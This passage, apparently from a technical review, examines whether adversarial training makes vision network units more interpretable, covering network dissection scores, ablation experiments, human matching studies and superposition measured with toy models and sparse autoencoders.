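To connect the units' labels with these answers, Chen and colleagues switched off each unit in turn. They first recorded which cue-conflict images a network classified correctly by shape and which by texture. They then set one unit's activation map to zero, ran the images again and counted the answers that changed. If $A_{\text{shape}}$ is the set of images the network originally classified by shape, $\hat{y}(x)$ its original answer and $\hat{y}_{-k}(x)$ its answer without unit *k*, the unit's Shape score is

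$$\text{Shape}_k = \left|\{x \in A_{\text{shape}} : \hat{y}_{-k}(x) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}\right|$$

The Texture score is the same count for the images that the network classified by texture.

Unit 19 in the fourth convolutional layer of the standard AlexNet has the label "spiralled", which Broden counts as a texture. The photographs that activate it most show circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Without this unit, the network changes its answer on 18 images it had classified by shape and 22 it had classified by texture. One of the 18 has the shape of a clock and the texture of a bicycle. The unit evidently helps the network recognise round objects by their shape, which the label does not indicate.

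On average, switching off a texture unit in the standard AlexNet changes almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, the two numbers are about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robust network's units are generalists that detect simple features and favour neither shape nor texture. This would help explain how a network with more texture units can rely more on shape.

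But the scores are raw counts, and neither network starts with equal numbers of shape and texture answers. The standard AlexNet gives about 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers, so a unit that mattered equally to both would have a Texture score about 2.8 times its Shape score. A two-to-one ratio therefore means that the network loses a larger share of its shape answers. The robust AlexNet gives about 1.9 times as many shape answers as texture answers, so equal scores mean that it loses a larger share of its texture answers.

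The same correction changes how three of Chen and colleagues' examples look. The ranges below allow for anything from 669 to 877 correct answers.

| Unit | Label | Shape score | Texture score | Shape answers changed | Texture answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet, layer 4, unit 19 | spiralled | 18 | 22 | 8–10% | 3–4% |
| Standard AlexNet, layer 5, unit 221 | cobwebbed | 3 | 17 | 1–2% | about 3% |
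| Robust AlexNet, layer 5, unit 110 | banded | 17 | 19 | 3–4% | 6–8% |

The "spiralled" and "banded" units have similar raw scores, but "spiralled" matters more to shape answers and "banded" matters more to texture answers. The "cobwebbed" unit, which helps the standard network recognise animals by their fur, favours texture on both measures.

The shares could mislead too. A network's less common kind of answer may be easier to overturn, because the network was closer to giving the other one. Texture units would be best compared with every other kind of unit in the same network. Chen and colleagues report that object and colour units show much the same pattern as texture units, leaning towards texture in the standard AlexNet and balanced in the robust one. The scores may therefore reflect how each network classifies these images overall more than what its texture units do. They still show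 that a texture label does not mean a unit is useful only for recognising texture.

### Networks trained on stylized images

Training on stylized photographs, like adversarial training, can make a network rely on shape. In these photographs, an algorithm replaces each object's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting or other image, so texture barely predicts the class. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on such photographs, and it follows shape in 81.37% of its correct answers on the cue-conflict images.

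Its labels resemble those of the robust ResNet-50, with more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it classified images by texture 79.7% of the time and had fewer texture units and more object and part units. The labels and the reliance on shape changed together in both directions, without any adversarial attack.

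Stylization makes texture useless for identifying objects, yet the network develops more texture detectors. This is hard to explain if those detectors exist to identify objects by their texture. They may instead detect edges and simple arrangements of lines, which later layers can combine into a shape. Object detectors in standard networks may depend partly on typical surfaces such as fur. If so, a network that learns to ignore surfaces would have fewer units labelled "dog" even if it still recognised dogs by their outline.

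Unfamiliar images could also partly explain the missing object detectors. Network dissection labels units using ordinary photographs, which the stylized network had never seen. The stylized network probably also classifies these photographs less accurately than the standard network does, so this comparison does not rule out lower accuracy as a cause.

### Lost concepts or missing words

The robust units may have lost the concepts of objects, as the counts of dog and cat detectors suggest, or they may detect outlines and simple patterns that Broden has no labels for. In the second case, a unit that detects a curved edge would get whichever label overlaps with it best. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation for at least some units, and suggest relabelling Broden's categories and adding patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

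Their pictures of "striped" units give some support. In the robust AlexNet, the best-matching "striped" unit in the first layer responds to edges, the one in the second to vertical bars, and the one in the third to tools. Tools such as hammers aren't striped, but they have long parallel edges. The label does fit the fifth-layer unit, which responds to grids and zebras. In the standard AlexNet, the images are much more varied, and the fifth-layer unit responds to dog faces among other things. On this small sample, "striped" describes the robust units better than the standard ones.

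A made-up example shows when the missing words would matter. Suppose a unit marks a thin ring along the edge of every clock, with half the ring's width inside the clock and half outside. If each clock has a radius of 1 and the ring has a width of 0.2, the ring covers 0.40π, of which 0.19π lies inside the clock. The IoU for "clock" is

$$\frac{0.19\pi}{\pi + 0.40\pi - 0.19\pi} \approx 0.157$$

This is well above the cutoff of 0.04. Now suppose the unit marks the edge of every round object, and that clocks are one of ten kinds of round object, all equally common and the same size. The mask is ten times larger, but its overlap with clocks is the same, so the IoU falls to 0.19 / 4.81, or just under 0.04. Broden's labels can therefore identify a unit that detects the outline of one kind of object, but not one that detects outlines shared by many kinds. If robust units detect general shapes, as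 Chen and colleagues believe, they are the kind of unit that Broden's labels describe worst.

Khan and colleagues' counts can't show whether these units detect outlines, because they also relied on Broden's list, which has no label for outlines. An easy first test would be to relabel the units in their networks using words such as "outline" and "curve", although CLIP may not be good at scoring images for such words. Adding annotated contours to Broden would be a better test. If many of the robust network's texture units then matched contours more closely than textures, their texture labels would have resulted from the lack of contours in the list.

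Both explanations can be true. If a unit that used to detect dogs now detects curved edges, "curved edges" describes it better than "spiralled", but it no longer detects dogs. A longer list of labels would correct the claim that robust units are texture detectors, but the object detectors would still be missing.

### Overlap and function

A more general objection would remain even if the list were perfect. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that a unit represents a concept only if the unit activates when the concept is present and removing the unit eliminates or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition, which a unit could meet by firing on every airplane even if later layers ignored it.

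Researchers can test the second condition by removing units, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, the network's overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that one unit reduced accuracy on some class by over 10%. How well a unit matched a concept predicted the largest drop its removal caused in any single class, but how selectively the unit responded to one class predicted this better.

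The 2023 critique finds these effects too small. It puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, and predicts that removing all 37 of one ResNet's airplane units would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes. But the effect of removing single units poorly predicts the effect of removing many, because the remaining units may compensate for the loss of one.

Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units in 2020. For each class, they ranked the units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one lowered the network's accuracy on that class. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

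| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same was true of other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units that were important to many classes tended to match their concepts more closely.

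This is a good reply to the claim that single units do not matter, but it only partly answers the objection about labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused and read the labels afterwards. A direct test would remove every unit labelled "snow" and check whether the network could still use snow to recognise a scene. They came closer to this test with a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched "tree", the area of trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. The labels did predict what these units did, though in a generator rather than a classifier.

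All these removal experiments used standard networks. Repeating the ski resort experiment on a robust network would also test whether its units are the generalists that Chen and colleagues describe. In the standard VGG-16, removing the 20 units most important for one class hardly affected accuracy on the other classes. If robust units detect simple features that many classes share, removing 20 of them should reduce accuracy on many classes.

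## Whether people find robust units easier to understand

Network dissection can describe a unit only with words from a fixed list, but a person can look at the images that activate the unit and work out what they share. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people do this for nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Theirs seems to be the only human study so far that includes an adversarially trained network. People did clearly better with the robust network's units when they learned from synthesized images, but the study found no clear advantage with photographs.

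### The matching task

In each trial, a participant sees two sets of nine reference images for one unit. One set activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and picks the one that goes with the strongly activating set. Guessing gives an average score of 50%. Participants don't have to name what the unit detects.

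The references are either photographs from ImageNet or images synthesized by feature visualization. The two new images are always photographs, so both conditions test whether the references help a person predict how the unit responds to real scenes.

Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. They recruited online workers until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each network and type of reference. Each person completed 40 trials, so 30 people judged each unit.

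### Scores for the robust network

When the reference images were photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Most differences between pairs of networks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that no design choice they tested, including the training scheme, makes units easier to understand.

They tested synthesized references on seven of the networks, leaving out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make the images for them. With these images, the robust ResNet-50 scored substantially and significantly higher than the standard one. It also scored higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were far more helpful than synthesized images for every network, including the robust one.

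The paper charts each network's scores but does not print the numbers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard ResNet-50's score with photographs as 83%. Anyone can compute the robust network's scores from the individual responses, which the researchers released as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

The tie with GoogLeNet may understate how well the robust network did. Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues readjusted only the most important settings for each network. They also took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each block, but took the ResNet units from a wider range of layers. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two ResNet-50s.

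### A clearer picture or a clearer unit

Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that robust networks give more recognizable pictures. The higher score confirms that these pictures are useful to people who had no part in making them. Adversarial training may have raised the score by making the units themselves easier to understand, or only by making gradient ascent produce better pictures of them.

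The photographs help separate these explanations because they are chosen without gradient ascent. If the units were clearer, scores should rise with both photographs and synthesized images. The results were closer to a rise with synthesized images alone, as expected if only those images were better.

In a made-up example, a standard and a robust network each have a unit that responds to dog heads. The photographs that most activate each unit are equally clear, and people choose correctly in 85% of trials for both. Gradient ascent produces a faint repeating pattern for the standard unit and a recognizable snout and eyes for the robust unit. With these synthesized images, people choose correctly in 60% of trials for the standard unit and 75% for the robust one. Someone who saw only the synthesized images would call the robust unit easier to understand, even though both units respond to photographs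 in the same way.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification fits this pattern, because purification should change a unit's synthesized images much more than its responses to photographs.

### How much the photograph scores can rule out

Before the main study, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot on GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, with themselves and other members of their laboratory as participants. The two networks' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers decided that a difference of at least 10 points would matter in practice and chose the number of units to detect one of that size. The main study may therefore have missed a smaller difference.

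Smaller differences could easily escape the study. If the scores of individual units have a standard deviation of 15 points in both networks, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{84} + \frac{1}{84}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval would then extend about 4.5 points either way. After correction for comparing nine networks in 36 pairs, the largest difference would have to reach roughly 7 points to count as significant. A robust network's true advantage of 5 points would often not be significant, although going from 80% to 85% would remove a quarter of people's errors. The photograph scores are therefore good evidence against a large gain in clarity but weak evidence against a modest one.

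Colin and colleagues also found that people can solve the task by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the new photographs, the other is probably the right answer.

To measure how well people do without informative references, researchers replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In 2023, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are about 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for the transformer, which reverses their order.

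Colin and colleagues did not measure a baseline for the robust ResNet-50. Equal scores for the two ResNet-50s would hide an advantage of about 6 points for the robust one if its baseline were as low as the transformer's, and a disadvantage if its baseline were above 60%. Elimination could also affect scores in the synthesized condition, since that condition includes weakly activating references too.

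### Beyond the strongest responses

The task covers only a tiny part of what a unit does. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the strongly activating references from the 180 ImageNet training images that activated it most, and the new photographs from the next 20. Together, these 200 images are the top 0.016% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. The weakly activating images came from the images that activated the unit least.

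The researchers also tried harder versions on the standard ResNet-50 and on CLIP ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture but was trained on images paired with captions. They kept the same references but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that point still activates the unit more than 99% of training images do, but about 12,800 training images activate it even more.

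Even this change lowered scores sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized images. Units that people understood well in the easy version did not necessarily stay easy to understand in the harder one. The plotted activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs do not seem to produce a distinct kind of response.

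The robust network was tested only on the easy version of the task. Its synthesized images might keep their advantage in a harder version if they show a pattern that the unit responds to at every strength. But the advantage could disappear with less extreme photographs if the images show only what produces the most extreme responses. The standard network's synthesized images were nearly useless at the 99th percentile, so even a modest score for the robust network there would be informative.

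A high score in the easy version also doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing. If a unit's top 200 images all show dogs and car wheels appear further down, participants never see the wheels. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar limit for CLIP-Dissect's labels.

### Scoring units without people

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the matching task by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a model tuned on human judgments of how similar two images are.

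Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new photographs, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)] - [s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)]}{0.16}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but the result could then never exceed about 0.65, whereas some units score 0.99. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

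For example, suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to its own references and 0.3 to the others, while the weakly activating one has a similarity of 0.4 to its own and 0.3 to the others. The difference is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives *p* = 0.87. If both photographs instead had a similarity of 0.3 to the strongly activating references, those references would be uninformative, but *p* would still be 0.65 because the machine can also gain by elimination, using the weakly activating photograph's greater similarity to its own references.

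The score's correlation with the human results from 2023 is 0.98 across network averages and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimate that, given the noise in the human scores, the highest possible correlation for single units is 0.82. The score also correctly predicted which units a new group of 236 people would find easy or hard.

Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated measure of interpretability in 2024 to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. They included a robust ResNet-50 and marked it in several charts, including one for a harder version of the task, but the text doesn't report a separate score for it or a test against the standard ResNet-50.

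The list of networks also includes two versions each of Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and three EfficientNets. Judging by their names, one version is standard and the other had some form of adversarial training. The adversarially trained EfficientNets appear to use AdvProp, which did not lower clean accuracy in the ResNet-50s that Chen and colleagues examined. Comparing each pair could show whether adversarial training changes the score when accuracy stays about the same, although the adversarially trained versions may not resist strong attacks.

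Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have lower machine scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. While a standard ResNet-50 was training, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then also fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that early in training, units detect colours and simple shapes, which people understand easily, and that more complex detectors later replace them.

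If that is right, a robust network might score well simply because it is less accurate and has more colour and texture detectors. Both views of robust training would then predict higher scores with photographs, one because the units are simpler and the other because they are cleaner, so a clear gain would not show which view is correct. The 2023 study found no clear gain, which is slight evidence against both.

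However, the link between accuracy and interpretability is not settled. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually have less interpretable units, based on automated measures checked against human judgments. The two projects measure different things, so both results could be correct.

A high score is also weak evidence that a unit is useful. The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, and the images that activated its units differed mainly in colour. A person may predict such a unit's responses quite well without learning anything about how a network recognizes dogs.

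When the references are photographs, scoring a network on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. Scoring Kim and colleagues' twelve robust ResNet-50s would therefore take about half a day, and would show whether scores rise with the perturbation budget.

### Pointing and describing

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. Participants saw a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature occurred in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The study compares six vision transformers, none described as adversarially trained, and its features are learned directions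 in a layer's activations rather than single units.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. Participants were most confident in describing features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, rating their confidence 3.68 out of 5 on average. But DINOv2 came last for locating features and for agreement between descriptions. The 2023 study had found something similar with synthesized images, where more confident answers were more often correct for at most two networks. People can therefore misunderstand a picture that looks meaningful to them, and the robust network's higher score is better evidence than how its pictures look.

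Colin and colleagues also found that people understood a network's features better when those features were active in small, well-defined regions. Across the six networks, this measure correlated at 0.91 with how well people located the features. Robust networks might do badly on this test if many of their units respond to large areas such as sky and ceilings. But six networks is a small sample, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong relation between people's scores for single units and how sharply activation varied within the units' maps.

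Both tasks could be run on a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Showing one group of participants only photographs and another only synthesized images would again distinguish units that are easier to understand from units whose pictures are just clearer. Unlike the matching task, the written descriptions would show whether people who understand a robust unit see an object in it or only a colour or a pattern.

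## Whether robust units are less polysemantic

If adversarial training makes units less polysemantic, each unit should respond to fewer unrelated things. Chen and colleagues measured this most directly, by counting every concept that a unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. Units matched an average of 26.07 concepts in the standard AlexNet and 22.43 in the robust one, 14% fewer. They report the same trend for ResNet-50.

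The count of more than twenty concepts per unit probably overstates how polysemantic the units are, since most of these concepts are likely related to one another or match too weakly to mean much.

### What the count includes

The cutoff of 0.01 is a quarter of the usual 0.04. In the earlier made-up example of a dog unit, the mask reaches this cutoff if it overlaps dogs in about 1,680 pixels, less than three times the 600 expected from a randomly scattered mask.

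Textures can count toward a unit's score by chance. A texture label covers a whole photograph, so each of Broden's 47 textures covers about 2.1% of the area of the texture photographs. A unit that marked 2% of that area at random would have an IoU of about 0.0104 with every texture, which is enough for all 47 to count. So the score may depend a good deal on how often a unit fires on close-up patterns of any kind, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

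The count also treats related concepts as separate. A unit for dog heads might match "dog", "head", "muzzle", "ear" and "brown", and perhaps "cat" as well, while a unit for open sky might match little besides "sky" and "blue". Replacing dog detectors with sky detectors, as the robust AlexNet does, could therefore lower the average number of concepts per unit even if no unit in either network responded to two unrelated things.

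A general weakening of matches would have the same effect. If every IoU in a network fell by a fifth, matches between 0.010 and 0.0125 would drop below the cutoff. With one match in seven in that range, the average would fall from 26 to about 22 concepts, although each unit would still respond to the same mixture in the same proportions.

Chen and colleagues argue that robust units fire for "significantly fewer inputs", which leaves less room for an attack. The number of Broden concepts a unit matches does not support this claim, because network dissection gives every unit's mask the same total area. A robust unit can therefore match fewer concepts without responding to fewer images.

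A better count would merge concepts that occur together or mean similar things, and would compare the two networks at several cutoffs. Dong and colleagues' consistency measure allows for related classes, and on ordinary photographs their robust networks scored slightly lower on it than their standard ones. But the measure penalises colour and texture units, so it does not settle the question either.

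Khan and colleagues found more variety in their robust network. This finding and the lower count can both be true, because they measured how the units of a whole layer spread over categories such as colour and object, whereas the count is for a single unit. Suppose that in a standard network two units detect dogs and one detects cats, while in a robust network one unit detects dogs, one detects red and one detects stripes. The robust layer is more varied, but every unit in both layers detects one thing. A layer can also become more varied while each of its units becomes more mixed.

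### A toy model of superposition

Since 2025, researchers have approached the question through superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so researchers cannot measure superposition there directly. They start from a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, where the features are known.

The version in Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, has *n* = 100 input features and *m* = 20 hidden units. Each input is a list *x* of 100 feature strengths, most of them zero. The model compresses the list into 20 numbers and tries to recover it:

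$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The biases *b* are learned offsets, and training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *x′*. Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction $w_i$ that represents feature *i* in the space of the hidden units. Before the bias and the ReLU, the model's reading for feature *i* is

$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2\, x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

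The sum on the right is the interference, the amount by which other features disturb the reading.

The earlier example of three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane shows how a network can tolerate this. Any two of the directions have an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU removes the negative readings, so the model recovers the input perfectly. If the first two features are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model recovers each at half strength. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning rarely present together. In the toy model, researchers control the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity.

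A feature that the model represents has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a length near 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of represented features, and dividing by the number of hidden units gives the features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|w_i\|^2$$

The three features in the plane score 1.5, and any score above 1 implies superposition. (The paper's formula divides by *n*, its symbol for the 100 features, but the definition requires the 20 hidden units.)

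### Why interference helps an attacker

On ordinary inputs, few features are present, so the interference is small and a negative bias can cancel it. But an attacker can add a little of every feature that interferes with the target. Each addition is negligible, but together they can exceed what the bias cancels. In a deep network, the attacker can do this again at the next layer, whose inputs are already slightly wrong.

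A short calculation shows how the danger grows. Leave out the bias and the ReLU, and suppose that the model represents all *n* features with directions of length 1, spread evenly over the *m* dimensions. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest change an attacker can make to one reading is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} w_i^{\top} W \delta = \epsilon\,\|W^{\top} w_i\| = \epsilon \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

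Without superposition, the number of features *n* is at most the number of dimensions *m*, and an attacker can change the reading of the target feature by at most ε. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the attacker can change it by up to about 2.2 ε, and four-fifths of that change comes through the other features.

The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe also let an attack add up many tiny responses. These mixtures can form without superposition, so a network could have both weaknesses, dense mixtures and superposition.

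### Adversarial training in the toy model

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models at different sparsities, ranging from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. They attacked each model with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input norm. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. But vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions. The calculation above does not predict this dip, probably because it ignores the ReLU, which removes the negative reading that one member of a pair causes in the other.

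Gorton and Lewis then trained new models at the same sparsities on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the robust models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model. Many robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

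In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to test which features a robust model drops. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were robust, with strengths multiplied by 6, and 70 were non-robust, with strengths multiplied by 0.2. Elimadi trained standard and robust models at four sparsities and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. At every sparsity, the robust model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest sparsities, the standard model dropped no features.

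The design made this striking match likely. At a sparsity of 0.90, a typical input contains about three of the strong features, each about 5.7 in strength, so the input's length is between 9 and 10, and the attack budget is nearly 1. A weak feature has a strength of only 0.19 when present. About seven are present at a time, so an attacker can erase them all with roughly half the budget. A model trained against such attacks gains almost nothing from features that the attacker can add or remove.

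Elimadi also limited the experiments to sparsities at which robust models consistently drop more features than standard ones. The difference disappears outside that range. Both kinds of model drop most features when features are present more than about 30% of the time, and represent all of them when features are present less than 2% of the time.

The toy model has no classes, whereas in an image classifier a non-robust feature is a faint pattern that helps to predict the class. Still, the result supports the earlier argument about fur and whiskers, that adversarial training should remove features because they are faint. It also gives a reason why fewer features would remain to share each unit. Elimadi tested no real network and leaves open whether less superposition would make a network easier to interpret.

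### Sparse autoencoders on an ImageNet network

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study a real network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. If the layer holds its features in superposition, the dictionary should recover more features than the layer has units.

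One study took ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages. Each autoencoder had a dictionary with eight times as many directions as the layer had units, but could use only 8, 16 or 32 of them to reconstruct each activation. At every limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. The study concludes that robust networks have less superposition, because a layer should be harder to reconstruct when it has more features and denser interference between them.

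The paper also states that its authors know of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error. One candidate is that fewer features are active in the robust network, with no superposition in either network. Suppose a layer has 512 units and both networks represent their features at right angles. The standard network has 400 features, with 60 active in each image, and the robust network has 200, with 25 active. An autoencoder limited to 32 directions per image can rebuild the robust layer perfectly but the standard one only approximately. Robust networks discard faint detail and classify ordinary photographs less accurately, so they may well compute fewer features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robust layers are simpler to describe, but weaker evidence about whether they have less superposition.

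The paper's description of the networks is also inconsistent. It gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50, whereas the stages of a ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 units.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary directions active for clean and attacked images. In the last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Attacks that work by activating many interfering features would produce such an increase, but a dictionary learned from ordinary activations may also need more directions to rebuild any unusual ones.

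### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training often does not reduce superposition, although the toy-model results suggest that it always does.

They also trained sparse autoencoders, but looked at how a layer divides its activity among the dictionary's features. Let $p_i$ be feature *i*'s share of the total activation, added up over many images. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

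$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Dividing *F* by the number of units *N* gives the measure of superposition, ψ = *F/N*. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units.

In a made-up example, an autoencoder finds four features in a layer of two units:

| Shares of the total activation | Effective features, F | Superposition, ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
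| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Features that the autoencoder rarely uses add little to the measure, so it is less sensitive to stray directions. But all three rows could describe the same four directions, so the number of effective features can rise because a layer uses its features more evenly, even if it represents no new ones.

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy models with known features. Its values, computed from autoencoders alone, correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. They recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way, because its absolute value changes with dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

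### When robust networks gain features

They then trained networks of several sizes, against projected gradient descent attacks, to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits and clothing, they also varied the number of classes from two to ten.

With two classes, the number of effective features rose with the attack budget, in some cases doubling. With ten classes it usually fell, by up to 60% in some layers. The falls were larger for images of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits. Networks with one layer of 8 units lost features on every digit task, but those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

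Bereska and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to give up some features. This does not explain several of the results. In some three-class networks, for example, a weak attack increased the number of features and a stronger one reduced it below its original level.

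The CIFAR-10 results are the most relevant to the detector counts, because Khan and colleagues used the same architecture, ResNet-18, on the same images. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. If the same happened in Khan and colleagues' robust network, a shrinking set of features could not alone explain its missing object detectors. Other features would have to replace them, perhaps finer distinctions between colours and patterns, or several variants of one shape.

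The ImageNet result does not necessarily conflict with this. ImageNet is demanding for a ResNet-18, so Bereska and colleagues would predict a loss of features there. When they narrowed the CIFAR-10 network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

However, the fourfold rise could be partly due to the method. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to a standard range before training their autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues describe no such step and used the same sparsity penalty throughout. The penalty grows in proportion to the activations, but the reconstruction error grows with their square, so larger activations make the penalty relatively weaker. In tests by Bereska and colleagues, a weak penalty let the autoencoder split one feature into many. If adversarial training enlarges a layer's activations, the number of effective features could rise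 for that reason alone. Repeating the measurement on rescaled activations would show whether it did.

A network can represent fewer features without its units becoming less polysemantic, as another of their experiments illustrates. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks trained on an artificial task. Earlier theoretical work had shown that dropout encourages polysemanticity, because a feature is more likely to survive random deletion if several units carry it. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these redundant copies use up capacity and leave room for fewer features. Adversarial training might have a similar effect, since a feature that many units carry may be harder to attack through any one of them. In that case, a robust network could have both less superposition and more polysemantic units.

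### Where the object detectors could have gone

Both views of robust training could be correct if it makes units drop features. Suppose a unit in a standard network responds strongly to dogs, because it detects fur, and also to gravel, whose fine grain looks similar. If adversarial training removes the response to faint, fine grain and leaves only a response to brown, the unit no longer works as a dog detector, but its meaning is simpler and cleaner.

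Single-unit labels would look much the same if the network still represented dogs, but only through combinations of units. Each unit might respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, with "dog" standing out only when the units' activations are added together. Or each unit might detect only one simple feature, such as brown or a rounded outline, which later layers combine to represent a dog.

| | Features dropped | Concepts spread over mixed units | Objects built from simple units |
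|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors among single units | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Unrelated concepts per unit | fewer | more | few |
| Can a combination of units identify dogs? | poorly | well | well |

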